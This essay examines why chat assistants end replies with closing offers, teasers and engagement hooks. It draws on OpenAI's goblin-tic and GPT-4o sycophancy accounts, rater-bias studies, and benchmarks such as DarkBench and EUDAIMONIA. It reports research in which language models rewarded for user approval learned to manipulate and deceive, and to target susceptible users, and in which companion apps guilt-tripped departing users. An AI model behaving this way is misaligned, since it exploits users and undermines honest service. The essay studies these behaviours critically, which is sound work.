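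The hedges also differed in kind. "I think" expresses doubt about the speaker's own knowledge, while "appears to be" describes what the evidence looks like. Leaving out every form of "suggest" and "indicate" lowers the ratio only from 1.48 to 1.44, so those words explain little of the difference. "Suggesting" often introduces an inference, as in "the snow is melting, suggesting that it is spring", so GPT-4V may have rated replies with that word higher because they interpreted the scene, not because they hedged.

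No study has varied these factors one at a time. An experiment could add the same hedges to right and wrong answers in both tasks and have both people and models rate every version. Without such an experiment, it is too broad to say that raters either punish or reward hedging.

The egg reply's "Cooking times can vary, but generally speaking" is closer to the vague replies that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested than to any of these hedges, because it expresses no doubt about the speaker's knowledge or any evidence. The vague replies made broad statements in place of specific ones. Reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs tested and chose the vague version far more often. The questions were about language research, where vagueness is an obvious fault, so the result may not carry over to cooking.

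### Raters never have to answer the offer

In a typical rating task, a person reads the conversation so far, compares two possible next replies and moves on. If one reply ends with an offer like "Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use hard-boiled eggs?", it may look more attentive. The rater only has to read the offer, but a user has to decide whether to accept every time one appears, and then wait for recipes that may be no good.

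Single-turn rating could discourage clarifying questions. A rater who compares "Do you want the yolk soft or hard?" with a complete answer sees one reply that finishes the job and one that doesn't. The question would improve the next reply, but the rater never sees it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this was why assistants often guessed what an ambiguous request meant. If they are right, single-turn rating could discourage questions that an answer depends on without discouraging questions asked after the answer.

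They tested an alternative that judges a clarifying question by what happens next, using short factual questions with several acceptable answers, depending on what the person meant. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model proposed several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. A simulated user, who had one particular answer in mind, replied to each clarifying question.
3. The model used that reply to give a final answer.
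4. The researchers ranked each clarifying question or direct answer by how many simulated users ended up with the answer they wanted. A tie went to the direct answer, so a question had to improve the outcome to win.

They trained three small models to ask better questions in this way and compared them with versions trained with an ordinary single-turn reward model. They scored the models using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and here reflects how well the final answers matched those that different users wanted.

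| Starting model | Before preference training | Single-turn reward model | Judged by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

All the models in this comparison asked a question every time, which would be tiresome for users. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time. When a question was unambiguous and the model's direct answer would have been right, it correctly skipped the clarifying question 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice. It was barely better than chance at recognising which questions people had labelled ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%). Judging questions by their results helped the models ask better questions but taught them much less about when to ask.

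The users in this study were simulations with a fixed answer in mind, and they never got bored or left. Real people might rate a clarifying question lower even when it helped. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) scored a reply by the probability a language model assigned to various user responses, which takes less compute than simulating the next turn. The most informative single response was "What are you trying to say?", whose likelihood identified the preferred reply in 66.6% of pairs on average. A similar score for offers could use the likelihood of "No, thanks", but it would miss users who say nothing.

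A developer could apply the four-step method to closing offers by asking raters to continue the conversation before they choose. A rater who had to turn down the recipes, or read them, could better judge whether the offer improved the reply. A tie would go to the reply without the offer.

### No direct audit of closing offers

No published study appears to have tested whether raters prefer a reply with a closing offer to the same reply without one. The 55% in the worked example is therefore a guess, and the true figure could be below 50%.

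The closest test is in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026). Fifty participants compared a direct answer with two other replies, one that asked for clarification or tried to keep the conversation going and one that asked a question out of curiosity. They often preferred the direct answer, but were more open to questions when someone wanted advice or help with creative work or research. The curious questions made people more interested in continuing. Where people prefer the direct answer, a reward based on their preferences would make curious questions rarer, while a reward for continued use would make them more common.

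These results don't show whether raters reward offers, because an offer follows an answer instead of replacing it, and the study grouped clarifying questions with attempts to keep people talking.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example of what a reward model can encourage in counselling. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. In the example, a person said that meeting their wife for ice cream after her dental appointment made them smile. A model trained on the reward model alone praised how they had "framed it", asked about a first date that nobody had mentioned, and then offered a choice of other topics. A model trained with the paper's correction asked one question about the ice cream. Both replies ended with a question, which is normal in counselling, so the example shows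 that the first reply did too much, not that the reward model favours closing questions in general.

Researchers could run a simple audit by taking replies that end with an offer, deleting only the offer and asking people which version they prefer. They could then repeat the test with reward models. They should separate plain questions from those where the user has shown a further need, and test teasers as well as ordinary offers.

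The audit would need to be larger than many earlier ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% requires about 780 independent comparisons, so a study with 100 pairs could easily miss an effect that training would amplify. Even a large public study would measure only its own raters' preferences, but a developer could run the same check on the ratings used to train its assistant.

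## Developers' own accounts: traced causes, corrections and written policies

Unlike outsiders, a developer can compare a model before and after each stage of training, look up which replies its reward signals favoured, and search the training examples. It also chooses which results to publish. OpenAI has published the fullest public account of how an assistant acquired a verbal tic, in this case mentioning goblins.

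### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases alarming at the time, and it gave no starting rate.

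Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in replies using "Nerdy", a preset personality that users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

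To see how large that difference is, imagine 100,000 replies that mention goblins 300 times in total.

| Personality | Replies | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 97,500 | 100 | about 1 |

Goblins therefore appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy replies as in other replies. The total of 300 is invented, but any total would give the same ratio.

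OpenAI argues that mentions of goblins would have appeared more evenly if they came from a general fashion in internet writing. That is persuasive, but their concentration in the nerdy personality doesn't by itself show that training caused the habit. That personality's prompt asked for playfulness, and people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher. Those replies may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Scoring them again with only those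 words removed would show whether the words themselves raised the score.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblin mentions also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions rose from 20 to 80 per 1,000 replies with the prompt and from 0.25 to 1 without it, both rates would quadruple, but the rate with the prompt would still be 80 times the rate without it. Most goblin mentions could therefore come from the small share of replies with the Nerdy prompt, even as the habit also grew in other replies.

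OpenAI believes a feedback loop made the problem worse. Some of the replies that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. These replies can become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and when OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

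GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit had become part of the model. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It did not report retraining GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so the loop is a likely but untested explanation for the increase.

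Mentions of goblins are much easier to trace than closing offers because "goblin" is a single word that is out of place in most conversations. Offers take many forms, and some are useful. A filter that removed every example with "Would you like me to" would also remove the question an assistant should ask before it spends $4,000 on a trip to London. But a reward could spread offers in the same way. For example, if a developer rewarded initiative in a product for planning projects, its assistant might start offering recipes to people who had only asked about boiling an egg. OpenAI's account makes this more plausible but doesn't show that it has happened.

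### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days. OpenAI announced in the 25 April 2025 entry of its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that it had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That could describe an assistant that makes more offers, but users mainly noticed the flattery. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

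OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. The company combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

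A small change in the signals' weights can be enough to make a flattering reply outscore a frank one. For example, a frank reply might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | The frank reply |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | The flattering reply |

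These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's explanation also changed slightly within a week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company presented thumbs feedback as something it already used to teach its models, and blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer post, it described the thumbs signal as new in this update. Both accounts can be true if earlier models used the feedback differently, but outsiders cannot check.

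OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

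Engagement could also shape an assistant through A/B tests without ever being a training reward. OpenAI says it examines "usage patterns" in these tests, along with thumbs feedback and side-by-side preferences. For example, one of two identically trained candidate models might make more closing offers. If its users send more messages and the company launches it partly for that reason, longer use has influenced which habits reach the public, but an audit of the reward signals would not detect this. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight usage patterns carry, or whether more use counts in a model's favour.

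The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal rewarded approval rather than time spent using the model. Someone can click thumbs-up and leave, or stay for an hour without clicking either button. So the GPT-4o case is good evidence that user feedback can produce a bad habit, but not that OpenAI rewarded long conversations.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to explain the known limitations of updates when it announced them, even minor ones.

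### ChatGPT's closing lines, by date

OpenAI wrote the release notes to announce improvements, but they are the closest thing to a public history of how ChatGPT ends its replies. Some cover closing lines, and others cover related habits such as caveats and padding.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | "More proactive" (withdrawn within days) |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends and caveats |
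| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less "teaser-style phrasing" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "Fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer replies that are too long or full of bullet points |
| 6 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Less repetition and less excessive structure |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing about closing lines |

In August 2023 OpenAI added suggested replies, which the app displays for users to click. These are separate from closing offers such as "Would you like me to…", which the model writes as part of its answer, so hiding the suggestions doesn't necessarily remove the offers. In December 2025 OpenAI gave users separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, but none for closing offers. Users who disliked the offers could still ask for plain endings in their custom instructions.

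*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which OpenAI published on 3 March to launch the model, includes answers from it and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, to the same four requests. Six of the eight answers, all except the two poems, end by inviting the user to write again.

Some of these invitations have a purpose. When a user wants help with the path of an arrow over a very long distance, GPT-5.3's reply ends with a request for the distance and the type of bow, which the calculation requires. GPT-5.2's reply includes a question about whether the arrow is for a story or for real archery, followed by an offer to proceed "either way", so the question seems less necessary.

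The baseball answers are harder to defend. The user had asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 offseason and why it mattered for the sport's long-term outlook. GPT-5.3's answer discusses the signing at length, then ends with an offer to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications", which it calls an interesting signal about the league's next phase. This teaser holds back an explanation about the sport's future, which the user had asked about. GPT-5.2's answer ends with a similar offer to explain whether the signing it chose helps competitive balance or "quietly undermines it". In its comments, OpenAI praises the relevance of GPT-5.3's answer but doesn't mention either ending.

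The company's examples show that the teaser habit was older than GPT-5.3, and that whoever approved them either didn't notice the teasers or didn't mind them. But eight answers picked to show off other improvements can't establish how often teasers occurred.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant. It announced the update in one sentence in the release notes, reporting that it "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing" and giving three examples: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Only the last two are necessarily teasers. The first can also introduce an ordinary, if perhaps unnecessary, offer, such as "If you want, I can convert that to Celsius".

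OpenAI did not name a cause. It also did not say how common the phrasing had been, how much it declined, whether the fix was new training or a new system prompt, or what limitations remained, despite the promise it had made after the GPT-4o rollback. The correction shows that OpenAI came to see the phrasing as a fault, which is slight evidence against the idea that the company wanted teasers. But a company that had rewarded them by accident, or had liked their effect until users complained, could have published the same sentence.

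Fixing a phrase may also leave the underlying habit in place. In another pair of launch examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2's reply starts with the assurance that they are "not broken". OpenAI calls that line unhelpful and praises GPT-5.3 for going straight to the answer. But the first sentence of GPT-5.3's reply is also reassurance, that there usually isn't anything wrong with people who struggle to date there, and the reply later adds "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure." The wording is better, but there is about as much reassurance as before. Similarly, a model that has stopped writing "If you want…" could make the same offer with "Want me to…?"

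The note of 5 May is also ambiguous, because "unnecessary follow-up questions" could mean either offers of extra help or clarifying questions that the model didn't need to ask. An assistant could ask fewer of one kind without asking fewer of the other.

OpenAI may have had an explanation for the teasers that it didn't publish. On 17 March, a day after the teaser update, it announced that it was retiring the Nerdy personality "to simplify options and improve response quality", without mentioning goblins. Six weeks later, it included the retirement in its account of how it had dealt with them.

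Developers can also disclose some causes more easily than others. Goblins are funny, and explaining them did OpenAI little harm. If it had found that a reward for longer conversations produced the teasers, publishing that would have meant admitting it had broken its stated commitment not to optimise for time that doesn't benefit users. Its openness about goblins is therefore weak evidence that it would disclose such a reward. The GPT-4o account is more reassuring because OpenAI admits a serious mistake in it, although the public had already noticed that problem.

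To explain teasers as thoroughly as it explained goblins, OpenAI would need to publish the reward scores for replies to the same task with and without a closing offer, and how common these offers were before and after each training stage. It should also disclose whether it considered the number of messages or time spent when it chose which model to launch.

### Changes made through the system prompt

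Developers can alter an assistant's habits overnight by changing its system prompt. When OpenAI realised that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In January 2026 it updated the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A user who noticed that replies ended differently that week could easily have attributed the change to new training.

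The goblin case gives outsiders a rare chance to separate the effect of an instruction from what a model learned in training. When OpenAI staff found GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, the company added an instruction to suppress the mentions. It later published a command that starts Codex with the lines about goblins removed from its instructions. Anyone with access to that model could run the same requests with and without those lines. The difference would show what the instruction does, and any mentions of goblins without it would show what the model had learned.

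Habits can also move from a prompt into training. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode, in which ChatGPT asks questions to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The company said that custom system instructions produced this behaviour and that it planned to train it into its main models once it had learned what worked. The release notes do not connect study mode to closing offers elsewhere. Still, questions that help a student think could become a nuisance if the model learned to ask one after every answer, and the habit would then no longer depend on the prompt.

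Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so users can check whether Claude is instructed to end its replies in a particular way. Such an instruction is a likely cause of that ending. If there isn't one, the ending probably comes from training, but users can't tell from the prompt which part of training produced it.

### What OpenAI counts as success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI addressed the suspicion that it seeks engagement. It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. By that standard, a teaser is a failure because the user has to stay longer to get something the assistant could have included.

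In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes a return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That is often true, but people may also return after a bad answer. A cook who got good advice about eggs may come back the next day to ask about rice, but so may one whose eggs came out soft, and both visits would count as successes.

A company that rewarded return visits would probably encourage different habits from one that rewarded messages. A teaser prompts another message within a minute, which doesn't increase the number of days someone uses the app. Remembering the user's plans, or offering to check on them tomorrow, would do more to raise that number. OpenAI described the measures it watches as a business but didn't say whether it had ever used return visits as a training reward. After the GPT-4o rollback, it had promised to give much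 more weight to "long-term user satisfaction" but hadn't explained how it would measure that.

OpenAI treats continued use as a signal in at least one part of ChatGPT. In August 2026 it changed its recommendations for plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, to favour those that people keep using after they install them. This is a sensible way to rank tools, and it affects the plugin directory, not the wording of replies. But it shows that the company has data on continued use and is willing to act on it.

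The August 2025 statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that wanted only to maximise the time users spend would have little reason to add them. But the reminders come from the app, and the model could keep making unnecessary offers between them.

In 2025 OpenAI argued that its goals matched users' because people who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe. On 9 February 2026 it began testing ads on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan in the United States, and by June it was extending them to the United Kingdom. Advertising usually earns more when people use a product more, so OpenAI now has a stronger financial reason to prolong conversations with users on those plans. It says ChatGPT's answers are independent of the ads. The timing doesn't suggest that advertising produced the teasers, since GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, before the ad test,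 and OpenAI cut back on teasers five weeks after the test began.

OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for revenue or time on site rules out only time that doesn't benefit the user. If a user accepts the assistant's offer of more recipes and stays another ten minutes, someone has to judge whether that time was a benefit. Both the user and OpenAI may be inclined to think it was.

### Written rules before and after October 2026

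The 2025 Model Spec gave fairly precise guidance on how to end some responses, such as when to ask "Anything else I can help you with?" The October 2026 version has far fewer rules about style.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The deletions included sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, and Mowshowitz objects to treating these as matters of style. The instruction to be curious is also relevant to conversational habits, because it gives a model that follows it a reason to ask questions that aren't needed for any task.

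Several of the new passages apply to the habits in the egg reply. Under the new Spec, if a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings where it can and ask for clarification where it needs to. The 2025 version had similar guidance. On hedging, the model should be truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This supports a warning about altitude but not "Cooking times can vary".

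The guidance on offers is looser. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should check with the user when it finds a new opportunity the user might want. That would justify telling someone booking a flight that a cheaper one leaves an hour later. Read broadly, it could also justify offering recipes to anyone who asks how to boil an egg. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Closing offers are often difficult cases, because whether one is welcome depends on small details of the conversation.

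The new Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That phrase fairly describes what training on single-turn ratings encourages. OpenAI would have to change its training, as well as its document, to act on the criticism. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, describes collecting difficult prompts to test how well models follow each principle. We would learn more from the results of such a test on closing offers than from the wording of the rule.

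Anthropic's main policy document for Claude is its constitution, a set of written principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened that difference. Rules are easier for outsiders to check. The 2025 Spec told the assistant not to ask "Anything else?" after a goodbye, and anyone can test whether it does. Reasonable people may disagree about whether an offer of recipes shows good character. But a rule about goodbyes does not prevent a tiresome offer in the middle of a conversation, which a considerate assistant would also avoid.

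OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. Replies from late 2026 are therefore a poor test of the new rules. If ChatGPT made fewer offers that November, an unannounced change to its system prompt would be at least as likely a cause as the new rules.

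## Tests for engagement-seeking

Someone who complains that an assistant makes closing offers "for engagement" could mean that the offers lead people to use the assistant for longer, that the developer trained the model on a signal of longer use, or that the model itself is trying to keep people there. These three claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
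| Offers lengthen use | Users who are randomly assigned replies with offers stay longer than users who get the same replies without them |
| A signal of longer use shaped the model | Training records show the signal, or two models trained alike except for that signal behave differently |
| The model pursues longer use | The model finds other ways to prolong a conversation when one way is closed to it, and stops when prolonging it is impossible |

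Only the claim about training describes engagement-seeking. The other two claims can be true or false independently of it. If a developer rewarded long conversations, the model could learn to write cliffhangers instead of closing offers. And a system prompt with the instruction "keep the customer talking" could make a model try to prolong that conversation without any special training.

To test whether a model is trying to prolong conversations, researchers could forbid it to end its messages with a question. If it asks closing questions only out of habit, its conversations should get shorter. If it is trying to prolong them, it might split its answer across several messages or hint at something it has left out. Researchers could also tell the model that the user has sent their last message and can't reply. An offer of more help can't prolong that conversation, so a model that still makes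 one is probably following a habit.

### Cases with a known incentive

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) reports an early case from Chai, an app for talking to companion characters. The researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether users kept the conversation going. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the app discarded those that the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer, from which the researchers extrapolated an increase of more than 30% in user retention.

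This is strong evidence that selecting replies for engagement can lengthen use. But the reward model only chose among replies the chatbot could already write, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot had developed any goal. The experiment also used a small, now very old model in an app people open for company, and someone who wants a cooking time may respond quite differently.

In *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, Jarboui and Memari (2025) describe a more recent example, a shopping assistant from the company Gorgias that handles about 200,000 messages a day for thousands of online shops. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, which they defined as the average number of rounds of interaction per session.

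The assistant has to decide whether to recommend a product or ask a question first. In the earlier version, a language model made that decision, but it couldn't see how many products each shop sold. "Nails" is a vague request in a shop with hundreds of nail products and a precise one in a general beauty store with only a few. The new version searches the shop's catalogue, scores the 50 closest products and calculates how evenly the scores are spread:

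broadness = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ ÷ ln k

Pᵢ is one product's share of the total score, Σ is the sum over all products, and k is the number of products. With four products, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a broadness of about 0.12, while four equal shares give 1. The assistant recommends something if broadness is below a threshold and asks one or two clarifying questions if it is above. Shops could choose among settings called educational, balanced and pushy.

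In an A/B test with real shoppers, the new version had longer conversations and slightly higher sales, though the increase in sales was not statistically significant. Conversations were longer partly because a shopper with a vague request now has to answer a question before seeing a recommendation. The questions may still have given shoppers a better idea of what to buy, even if they didn't buy it that day. The test can't show whether they did, because neither the number of rounds nor the number of sales measures how well shoppers were served.

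At Gorgias, a numerical rule outside the language model decided when to ask a question, and the company judged that rule by conversation length. This incentive shaped the product but was not part of the model's training. Someone reading only the transcripts might conclude that Gorgias had trained the model to prolong conversations.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models by rewarding them for positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

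That selectivity suggests the pursuit of a goal more strongly than a fixed habit would, because the behaviour changed with the chance of success. However, the reward was for approval rather than time spent, and the users were simulated. The main lesson for tests of engagement is that an average can hide a problem. If an assistant used teasers only on the few people most likely to respond, a random sample of replies might contain almost none.

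An instruction can also supply the incentive. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-5-nano, in five sales scenarios. The model proposed a next step in all five when told to act as a seller, and in two without that instruction. The p-value was 0.25. Five scenarios were too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because the p-value would have been 0.0625 even if the instruction had changed every reply.

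The new proposals were not clearly better for the buyer. The model chose a suitable product in three of the five scenarios under both instructions. When one buyer said they might outgrow an office after six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract. In four scenarios, the sales version also offered to do things it had no tools to do, compared with two for the general version. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to a rival sales agent, which is a reason to want a larger, independent test.

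### Replies to a goodbye

A goodbye is a good place to look for engagement-seeking because the user has just made clear that they want to stop. When people talk to each other, they normally raise any other topics before saying goodbye.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the app replied with a manipulative tactic. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some had the character act as though it could physically hold the user back. One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so they are not inevitable in companion apps.

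The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times compared with neutral replies. Even a 14-fold increase can mean a short stay, because most people leave almost at once after a neutral farewell.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A user who writes "Stop guilt-tripping me, I have to go" has sent another message, which a measure of engagement would count as a success. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, so a company that wants to keep customers for years may have good reason to avoid these tactics.

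This is the clearest evidence available that a closing move can prolong use, and it includes a randomised comparison. It doesn't show how the apps acquired the tactics. A developer could have written them into a character's instructions, a reward for longer conversations could have favoured them, or the model could have copied clingy characters from fiction. It also doesn't show that general assistants use the same tactics, and an offer such as "Would you like me to suggest some recipes?" puts much less pressure on the user than "You're leaving already?"

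### What benchmarks count as a hook

*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure manipulative design in language models. It used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of behaviour. One was user retention, defined as trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The highest rate of user retention was 97%, for Meta's Llama 3 70B. These results aren't direct evidence about closing offers, because a reply could meet the definition without one, and a reply with three might not meet it. The models tested are also long out of date.

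*EUDAIMONIA* tests for engagement-seeking more directly. It defines engagement hooks as tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". Hooks are one of nine behaviours it tests for, alongside flattery, claims to have emotions and failure to say that the assistant is an AI. The researchers published results for 22 models in May 2026 and later added four models released that September.

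They built the test in several steps:

1. They searched 1.4 million English opening messages in WildChat for casual chat in which ChatGPT's reply showed one of the behaviours. After removing near-duplicates, they had 322 messages.
2. Language models rewrote other messages to make the behaviours more likely while keeping the topic and tone, which added 647.
3. Three older models answered every message. If any of them showed one of the nine behaviours, the researchers added a check for that behaviour on that message. The result was 3,147 checks on 969 messages.
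4. Each of the 26 models answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies.

The researchers also tested 16 models on later turns of 229 real conversations, which they have kept private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Checks failed, opening messages | Checks failed, later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
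| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because a model fails a later-turn check if any of its replies shows the behaviour. The private conversations still help check the September models, whose developers could have seen the public messages. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, so their low rates probably don't come from memorising the test.

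These rates cover all nine behaviours, so a model can do well overall while using plenty of hooks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36.3% of the checks for hooks, and 34.1% when it could reason at length before answering. Grok 4.7 had the lowest hook rate of the 26 models, and the highest rate was more than 50 percentage points above it. This gap suggests that training a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce hooks, although it doesn't show what the developers did differently.

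Hooks were common in the real conversations. According to the *EUDAIMONIA* project page, they account for 228 (23.8%) of the checks on unaltered WildChat messages. In the later-turn conversations, they made up 126 (46%) of the 273 cases of bad behaviour that the researchers confirmed before adding further checks.

The researchers tested for hooks only with messages that had already drawn one from ChatGPT or one of the three older models, or that they had rewritten to draw one. The 36.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore a failure rate on messages chosen because they tend to cause failures. None of these percentages measures the share of ordinary replies that contain a hook.

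The selection also leaves out most of the situations in which people complain about closing offers. The first filter discarded programming, editing and plain factual questions, with "What is the capital of France?" as its example. It would also have discarded the egg question. Most of the remaining messages were about personal development, small talk, entertainment or spirituality. A model could score well on these and still end every cooking answer by offering a recipe.

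### Would the judge flag a useful offer?

The judge's instructions list eight kinds of hook. Some are hard to defend, such as withholding information the assistant could give at once, or making the user feel guilty for having been away. Others include ordinary courtesies, such as "Feel free to reach out anytime" and "Try it and let me know!"

That last example could flag helpful behavior. It resembles inviting a user to report whether a suggested fix for a computer error worked, and a judge has to decide whether it goes beyond what the user asked for.

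The recipe offer is a borderline case. It matches none of the eight kinds exactly, but the general definition covers any tactic that extends the conversation beyond the request, which could describe almost any follow-up offer. A judge would probably pass the recipe offer if it relied on the list, but might not if it relied on the definition.

Different judges interpreted the instructions differently. When other models judged the same replies, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of those tested for hooks, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%. The researchers then compared the models' judgments with people's on a sample of 20 replies, each labelled by two annotators.

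| Who judged the replies for hooks | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The other human annotator | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most reliable of the three models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had revised the instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading. The human annotators used the same instructions, so their agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently. It doesn't show that the definition separates useful offers from manipulative ones. If the instructions had called every closing question a hook, the annotators could have agreed perfectly while labeling useful questions like "Did that clear the error?" as hooks.

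Small changes in a user's wording could also change the result. The researchers rephrased 18 messages without changing their meaning and compared the verdicts on the new replies with those on the original replies. For hooks, the verdict changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other behaviour. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the wording, because the models' replies are partly random and could have differed even if the original message had been sent again.

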